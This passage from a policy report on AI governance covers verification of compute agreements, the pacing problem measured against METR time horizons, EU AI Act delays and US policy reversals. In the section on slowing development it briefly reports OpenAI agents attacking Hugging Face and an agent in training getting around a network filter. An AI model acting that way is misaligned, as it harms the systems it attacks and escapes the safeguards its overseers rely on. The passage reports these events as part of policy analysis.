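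The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and inspections would have revealed how poorly prepared Britain was. The Soviet-American missile limits of 1972 became possible once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspecting it would have helped the Americans who wanted to overthrow him.

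The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. Negotiators settled on narrower measures, including a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

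Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and the secrecy problem doesn't fully explain every one. The 1987 treaty also depended on Soviet political leaders deciding that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take the risk of an agreement with intensive checks.

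Another objection is that detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that detection leads to punishment, so if NIPP is right, better inspection wouldn't be enough. NIPP also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical.

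### What inspectors could check now

Agreements on frontier AI would probably limit computing power, because chips are easier to track than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and examines which checks would fail first as building a dangerous model takes less computing power.

| Task | What is feasible now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow new chips | Track them from the few factories that make them | Governments willing to open the factories to inspection |
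| Watch a known data centre | Inspectors, cameras and power meters, or switching the chips off | Chips that reliably count their own operations; proofs of what a model was trained on that reveal nothing else |
| Find a hidden data centre | Satellites for sites above about 10 megawatts, plus informants and sales records | A reliable way to find smaller sites |

Hidden sites are the weakest point. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the companies that own 15.7 million chips, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

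Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses a third of that, a site of this size would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 35 days, and 10²⁶ in almost a year. Satellites might therefore miss a site that could train a model at the EU's threshold, but not one that could keep training frontier models.

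For known data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think that today's methods would be technically sufficient, partly because inspectors could always have the power cut. But they don't consider legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, and their method assumes that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states would refuse such access, because a company's model weights, its training methods and perhaps its military customers' work are all in the same building as the chips.

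Governments could reduce this problem in several ways:

- **Narrow sensors.** Like the missile sensor, a device could measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips and report only whether the pattern breaks the rules. Ansari notes that nobody has published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use.
- **Evidence of tampering.** Ansari argues that governance hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with. As with the seals that IAEA inspectors use, tampering only has to leave a trace.
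- **A neutral inspector.** A third party could see everything and report only violations, but both sides would have to trust it.
- **Switched-off chips.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that, until remote methods mature, chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or to stay off. Idle chips reveal no secrets, but they also earn nothing.

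Even if governments controlled chips perfectly, AI could still advance through better data and algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check a ban on certain research. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and few people can push the frontier, which should make the work easier to monitor. Once AI does the research, inspectors will learn much less by watching those people.

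### One sudden lead under four theories

Suppose that in March 2029 American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory uses AI to do most of its research and is a year ahead of any American rival. The incident channel works, and the two governments have met regularly for two years.

| Theory | What the governments do | The world in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Washington cuts off chip sales and considers sabotage; Beijing won't discuss limits while it leads | An arms race, then perhaps a narrow deal if America catches up |
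| Institutionalism | Beijing shares safety tests to keep the talks and trade going; Washington holds back its sanctions | Joint testing, with arguments over who sees what |
| Constructivism | Officials treat the news as a new Sputnik, or as a danger to both countries | A race or joint limits, with the same technology |
| Domestic politics | The president negotiates limits that the Senate won't approve; Chinese ministries disagree about inspections | A signed treaty, unratified and partly observed |

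On a scale from 1 to 5, these four worlds might score 1, 4, either 1 or 5, and 3, respectively. The realist's world changes when the balance of power does, so a planner should watch the size of the lead. In the world shaped by domestic politics, the lead matters less than Senate votes, and under Vaynman's theory a president two months into the job might also have an unusual opening to cooperate.

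The unratified treaty has a precedent. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed a second agreement on long-range missiles in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on ratification, but both countries broadly kept to the limits until 1986.

Each theory also has some support in current relations. Trump sounded like a realist in September when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times reported. Beijing seems to be playing at Putnam's second table, American domestic politics. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that divisions within the Trump administration are driving the latest chip curbs, and that Xi's team needs to negotiate with the friendlier parts of the administration. CNA's *Warm embrace,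 fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the truce.

The Straits Times also reported Trump's assurance to Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble while both men were in power. An institutionalist would find less comfort in this, because institutions are supposed to outlast leaders and Trump has two years left in office. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how governments abandoned several Cold War treaties, including the 1987 treaty, before Russia suspended the transparency measures of its last major nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023. Agreements between enemies can work for decades, but they seem to need at least some continuing interest on both sides.

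### Shared terms and the time an agreement takes

In September 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. This would address the main gap in the incident channel, which has no agreed threshold for an alert. It also requires no inspections, so the secrecy problem hardly arises, which a realist would say is why it is easy to propose.

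Vague terms have damaged agreements before. The 1972 U.S.-Soviet arms limits restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides never agreed on a definition. The Soviet Union then replaced one of its missiles with a much larger one, which American critics called a violation.

Washington and Beijing don't yet share a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September announcements, in which the White House set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government an "AI" dialogue. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms.

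Many specialists want the official talks to stay modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices without negotiating limits. They want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they draw from a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva. This pairing may be hard to arrange, since no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or the diplomacy, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

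In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the two countries' military talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998, as a model. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see value in them. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024, so the two countries lacked this channel when tension was high.

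Past arms control talks suggest roughly how long a binding limit on AI might take to negotiate. Formal talks took about two and a half years for the 1972 missile limits, almost five for the 1963 partial test ban and six for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If AI talks began in September 2026 and took as long, they would end in early 2029, mid-2031 or late 2032. These dates are optimistic because the examples exclude talks that failed, and because Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate a binding limit.

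Developing the means to verify a treaty could take longer than negotiating one. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would be in widespread use between 2032 and 2034 if chip companies began work on them now. A scenario set in 2030 could reasonably include shared terms, incident alerts and perhaps a limit on something that satellites can see. A treaty that depends on those chips belongs in a later scenario, unless the two governments are frightened enough to switch chips off.

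## Whether law can keep pace with AI

Even the quickest of the three Cold War arms agreements took about two and a half years to negotiate, and domestic law can take longer. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, while the technology "advanced with increasing speed", according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. A strong law could therefore arrive after the developments it was meant to control. Some people conclude that the timing of governance matters more than its strength.

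### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no rules at all. One of his examples is American air-quality law, in which Congress tied the requirements for polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute orders the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically.

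*Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, argues that the worry about law falling behind technology rests partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside. Laws also shape what companies build, and many don't depend on a particular technology. A ban on hiring discrimination, for example, still applies when software replaces the recruiter.

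David Collingridge described a related dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, when it is easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Technology Liberation Front's 2018 post *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* treats this as more or less the same as the pacing problem. But a legislature that could pass laws overnight would still face the dilemma, because it wouldn't know what to put in them. CFG worries about this too, warning that the EU may have locked its institutions into a path that won't fit how AI develops.

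*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that governments have managed new technologies fairly well in two situations that bear on AI. In one, the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar, as with pollution from new kinds of engine. In the other, nobody can calculate the risk well, but a few competent operators can build in precautions, as in civil aviation. The article lists AI among the hard cases because the term covers many loosely related abilities. That description fits the use of AI better than the training of frontier models, which a few companies do at large sites.

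The dilemma also affects whether early governance is better than strong governance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes 1 unit of harm in the first year and that the harm doubles every year, for a total of 31 units over five years. A weak rule that prevents 30% of the harm from the start prevents 9.3 units. A strong rule that prevents 80%, but only from the fifth year, prevents 12.8, because most of the harm comes late. Fast growth alone favours the strong rule. The weak rule prevents more if the industry has become so entrenched by the fifth year that legislators settle for preventing 40%, which is only 6.4 units. The weak rule may also be better if an early harm is irreversible.

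### Measuring how late a law is

A scenario builder can treat timing as a variable by dividing the time between a rule's proposal and its enforcement by the time AI capability takes to double. A ratio of 1 means that capability doubles once before officials can enforce the rule, and a ratio of r means that it grows by a factor of 2^r.

The usual measure of capability here is the task horizon published by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The table shows how much horizons grow during lags of different lengths.

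| Lag from proposal to enforcement | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 256 times |

If a law takes 24 months to go from proposal to enforcement, and the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, that length will double six times before the law is enforced. If models could do 16-hour tasks when legislators proposed the law, they could do tasks of about half a working year by the time officials enforced it. Cutting the lag to a year would reduce the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold.

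These figures are rough. The confidence interval around METR's 131 days runs from 107 to 161, which puts two years of growth anywhere between 23 and 113 times. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (LessWrong, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which alone determines the two-year growth, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

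The tasks may also not resemble real work. On 20 November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research, and that the gap with the forecasts is growing. If capability at real work doubled only once a year, the 24-month law would face fourfold growth instead of 64-fold.

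### Why risk does not grow as fast as the horizon

A model whose horizon is 64 times longer is not 64 times as dangerous. Suppose that a damaging cyberattack would take an expert 40 hours, and that a model's chance of completing it is

horizon ÷ (horizon + 40 hours).

This is a simple version of the curve METR fits to its results, and it gives 50% when the horizon is 40 hours.

| Horizon | Chance of completing the attack |
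|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 8 hours | 17% |
| 64 hours | 62% |
| 4,096 hours | 99% |

The first 64-fold increase raises the chance by 60 percentage points and the next by only 37. For an attack that takes an expert a year, the second increase would matter much more. So a regulator needs to know which dangerous tasks AI becomes able to do during the lag, and the ratio doesn't measure that.

METR's tasks are also self-contained problems, mostly in software, with a clear test of success. An attacker faces messier conditions and defenders who may be using the same models. The curve averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

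### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for them in June 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and the duties began a year later, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026.

The lag for general-purpose models was 63 months from the original proposal. That is nine doublings at the seven-month rate, or 512-fold growth. The lag from Parliament's text was about 38 months, which gives about 43-fold growth at the seven-month rate and more than 700-fold at the four-month rate. The second measure is fairer, because in 2021 nobody had proposed the duties that the Office now enforces. Even 38 months probably overstates the law's delay, since companies start to prepare before a regulator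 can fine them.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will take effect even later. They were due in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a law that simplifies EU digital rules, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first delay adds four doublings at the four-month rate, and the second adds three. These doublings are a poor measure of the harm, though, because even a tool far from the frontier can discriminate against job applicants.

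The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, or two doublings, though CFG had expected the Act to be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. But the EU has only shown it can move this quickly on a change that few companies had a reason to oppose, because it postponed duties.

### What European experts expected in 2024

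Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi survey that maps where experts disagree instead of pushing them towards consensus. Twenty-nine European officials, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives answered at least one of its two rounds in mid-2024. About 21 or 22 answered each first-round question, and only two of them came from industry.

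Eighteen of 22 experts thought that AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Eighteen of 21 wanted the world to have robust instruments of global AI governance, such as treaties or UN bodies, by 2030. On whether it would, Ojanen and colleagues report that 68% were "neutral to unlikely", which sounds more pessimistic than the answers were. Eight thought it unlikely, eight were neutral and six thought it likely. If two of those who thought it unlikely had been neutral instead, as many would have thought it likely as unlikely.

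Some respondents rejected the premise. One wrote that regulation sets out values that new technologies have to meet, "not the other way around". In the second round, the experts rated money and staff for enforcement as the most important factor in keeping EU rules up to date, followed by updates to the Act. Both ranked above a technology-neutral definition of AI, the EU's usual method. The survey took place before the Omnibus and the incidents of 2026, and the paper notes that a panel with so few people from industry may have had more faith in formal regulation.

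### Faster instruments and what they give up

Marchant's remedies for the pacing problem include quicker rule-making, self-regulation, compulsory reviews and laws that expire. Each gives something up.

| Instrument | Example | Speed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's reporting order of October 2023 | 90 days for officials to begin requiring reports | Permanence, since a successor can revoke it |
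| Delegated rule | A change to the AI Act's 10²⁵ computing threshold | Months, including at least three in which Parliament and member states can object | Scope, since the Commission can adjust duties but not invent them |
| Technical standard | European standards for high-risk systems | Years, and the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline | Public control, since specialists, many from industry, write the text |
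| Sunset clause | The American assault weapons ban of 1994 | No faster the first time | Survival, since opponents win by doing nothing, as in 2004 |
| Company commitment | Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Days | Enforcement |

At the four-month doubling rate, growth over the reporting order's 90 days would be about 1.7 times. Biden could act that quickly because he had an existing statute to rely on. The Commission can likewise change the computing threshold quickly only because legislators spent years agreeing to let it. Legislators can therefore do the slow work early, by giving an agency broad powers to inspect and stop models, and leave the details until the danger is clearer. This eases Collingridge's dilemma, but it makes the agency's aims and independence matter much more.

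Anthropic's pledge shows how company commitments fail. In February 2026 the company rewrote it so that it would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can quickly change its own promises, and a promise to pause is hardest to keep in a close race. Four fifths of the experts in the second round of the Delphi study opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One complained that developers had not given British testers the early access they had promised.

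### Slowing development instead

Slowing the growth of AI horizons would also lower the ratio of legislative lag to doubling time. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 8-fold during a 24-month lag, the same growth as if legislators halved the lag and the doubling time stayed at four months.

In 2026 this idea moved from campaigners to the companies. In July a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating pace within the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

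OpenAI had already stopped some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. At the four-month doubling time, two weeks of growth is about 9%. In late September, after an agent in training got around a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that let them operate tools. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and only OpenAI can judge when that condition is met.

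In December these pauses still depended on the companies' own decisions, and the White House accord that six of them signed in September is voluntary. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

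The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that recursive self-improvement (the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear) could be less than a year away. He adds that governments could stop the companies, or the companies could stop themselves. If he is right about the timing, even a strong law with a two-year lag would come too late. METR itself saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion, so waiting for AI to slow down would be risky.

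In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the dangers and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes such successes to small, closely connected research communities and to governments' control of research funding. AI developers are also few, but they compete for customers and raise their own money.

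### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would not slow down too, and a one-year pause would more than use up a seven-month lead. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to avoid this, but coordination among rival companies might break competition law, and global limits would need monitoring that governments don't yet have. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and a pause by two companies would give the others a chance to catch up.

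If AI helps to find medicines, longer delays to AI will harm more patients. How many depends on which work slows down. A pause in training new frontier models would still let researchers use existing ones, which may be able to help with many more discoveries.

A pause could also give regulators less warning than steady growth would. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips and improving their methods, the first models afterwards might make a year's progress at once. Slower, continuous training would avoid this but would be harder to verify than a complete stop.

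Naam's argument is a reason to doubt that a slowdown is needed. If AI is much worse at real work than at METR's tasks, governments have more time to write better laws than the ratio suggests. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against this, but they also come from an index of easily checked tasks, which METR says may exaggerate the improvement.

Perhaps the hardest objection to a pause is that governments might waste the time. The EU spent eight months of 2025 and 2026 giving companies up to 16 more months to comply with its rules for high-risk AI. The case for a pause would be stronger if it ended on a condition that someone outside the company could check, such as a regulator finishing its tests of the new safeguards.

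## Whether AI policy lasts: reversals and partisan change

A government that can adopt a rule quickly can often repeal it just as quickly. Most scenario sets don't allow for this, because they hold governance at one level until the end date. US federal AI policy has changed so often since 2023 that no single level would describe it.

### The federal record, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden's reporting order lasted from 30 October 2023 until 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed a second order directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and suspend or revise it if necessary, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

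A week before Biden left office, his administration also issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy none, and most of the world had a quota. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

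Policy on chip sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit Biden's limits. It allowed the sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. Six months later the department tightened policy again with the rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

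Trump's position on safety has changed less than it may seem. In mid-September 2026, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord with six technology companies. The accord calls on the companies to monitor their models during training, pay for outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

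On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the group has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, so its recommendations would be due around the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published so far gives the group a role in enforcing the accord, and that Trump still rules out federal regulation.

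The administration has been more consistent about state AI laws, which it has tried to override since 2025. Its main attempts were the executive order of December 2025, the legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado still gave way in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies mostly on notices. No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

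### What caused the reversals

| Earlier policy | Lasted | What replaced it | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order for large training runs | 15 months | No federal reporting duty | Change of party |
| Diffusion rule | 4 months | No quotas | Change of party, and complaints from chip companies and allies |
| Ban on H20 sales to China | 3 months | Licences, then a share of revenue | Nvidia's lobbying and trade bargaining |
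| Ban on chips as strong as the H200 | 38 months | Case-by-case sales | One leader changing course, and Nvidia's lobbying |
| Licence requirement for two Anthropic models | 18 days | No requirement | One administration changing course |
| No federal safety commitments from companies under Trump | 20 months | Voluntary accord | AI incidents, and calls from the companies themselves |

The last column is partly guesswork, since several causes were usually present at once. But only the first two reversals followed a change of party. A scenario in which policy changes only after presidential elections would have missed the other four.

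Industry pressure sometimes pushes towards stricter rules. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates, started with more than $100 million, including $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a rival fund that supports more regulation.

Officials can also use rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Supporters of selling chips to China say a ban would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, while supporters of a ban say controls have slowed China's progress. Both sides could agree with Clayton, who told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

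### How far AI divides voters by party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats were, but by June 2025 the gap had closed. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found in the same year that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

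In a 2026 poll of Americans cited by Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), 79% said safety mattered more than having frontier models. If each party makes up about half the public, at least 58% of either party must have agreed, even if everyone in the other party did.

The parties differ more over the race to lead in AI and over whom to trust to regulate it. Pew's June 2026 survey found a 20-point partisan gap on whether it is important for the United States to lead in AI. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, a difference that probably reflects who was president. The questions differ from year to year, so these polls can't show whether partisan division over AI is growing.

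The present bipartisan agreement on AI safety may not last. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats said global warming had begun. By 2008, 41% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said so. Voters often take cues from politicians, and politicians in both parties still work together on AI. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for tighter chip controls in January 2026, and a new House group on AI safety has leaders from both parties.

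### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. When they take over in January 2027, they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees, according to Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

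But Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so on these numbers Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to end debate on a bill, which usually takes 60 votes.

The morning after the election, Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) predicted a law within months requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it because Republicans will now defy him more readily and AI companies, expecting a Democratic president after 2028, will oppose regulation less. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious. It sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

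The bill to watch is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its first version would have stopped states from adding several kinds of duty. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. That might produce a stronger bill, but one less likely to get past the veto or survive the next Republican majority.

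Congress may act on chips before the Democrats arrive. In November, allegations of chip smuggling at one of Nvidia's large customers weakened Nvidia's influence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December leaders of both parties had agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the new bills would stop a president from trading the controls away.

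### What makes a policy hard to reverse

The Paris climate agreement shows how often US policy can change when each president can act alone. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 without seeking Senate approval, Donald Trump withdrew in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026.

Statutes usually last longer than executive orders, particularly if both parties voted for them. Biden signed two large industrial laws in August 2022. Seventeen Republican senators had voted for the CHIPS Act, which subsidised chip factories, and none for the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of the clean-energy tax credits and raised the credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Bipartisan votes may not fully explain the difference, because Republicans have other reasons to like chip factories, and popular policies are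 more likely to last and to attract votes from both parties.

Some statutes leave the president with most of the power. The January version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block a chip licence by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. A president can veto such a resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The Senate failed to override him.

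Companies may defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. In 2018 American power companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its limits on mercury pollution because they had already spent about $18 billion meeting them. The agency withdrew part of the legal basis for the limits in 2020 but kept the limits.

A funded agency can also keep a policy going, though less reliably. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and merging it into the State Department in 1999 took another act of Congress. The federal centre that tests AI models has no such protection, and the Commerce Department could change its name and remit by announcement. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would write some existing AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

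Treaties last longer than informal deals, but a president can leave them too. The 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each lasted about 30 years before an American president withdrew. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Senate never ratified, within three years.

### Giving each period a chance of reversal

A scenario builder can represent volatility by giving each policy a yearly chance of reversal, p. If p stays the same, the chance that the policy lasts n years without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an illustrative rate of 25% a year, the chance of lasting four years is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

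| Kind of policy | Yearly chance of reversal | Chance of lasting four years |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement or licensing decision | 50% | 6% |
| Executive order | 25% | 32% |
| Statute that one party passed | 10% | 66% |
| Statute that both parties passed and companies have paid to follow | 5% | 81% |

A constant reversal rate is wrong for policies that depend on who is president. Suppose an order from January 2027 has a 10% chance of reversal in most years but a 50% chance in 2029, after the next inauguration. Its chance of surviving to the end of 2030 is 36%, close to the 32% from a steady yearly rate of 25%. But its chance of surviving to the end of 2028 is 81%, compared with 56% at the steady rate. A hospital that needs the order only through 2028 could rely on it much more under the varying rate.

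Governments also restore policies they have dropped. Suppose a reporting rule is in force today, and each year there is a 25% chance that the government drops it if it is in force or restores it if it is not. After four years, the rule has about a 53% chance of being in force, including a 32% chance that it never lapsed. A scenario set in 2030 could therefore include a reporting rule that looks stable but was dropped and restored, leaving a gap in the records.

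We can't estimate p directly from the American cases, because a list of reversals leaves out the policies that survived. The ban on selling China the strongest chips has lasted since October 2022 under both Biden and Trump, although the limit has moved. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, has also survived since January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it.

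### What companies and rivals do when they expect a reversal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requires a testing programme that costs a developer $30 million to set up, and that ignoring the rule costs $10 million in fines for each year it is in force. If the rule is permanent, the fines over four years would total $40 million, so the developer complies. If the rule has a 25% chance of disappearing after each year, the expected fines are 10 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42), or about $27 million, so ignoring it is cheaper. In this example, complying is cheaper only if the yearly chance of reversal is below about 19%.

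Expecting a reversal can also help cause one. A developer that waits to comply has no testing programme to defend, so it has more reason to lobby for repeal than the power companies that had already bought mercury filters.

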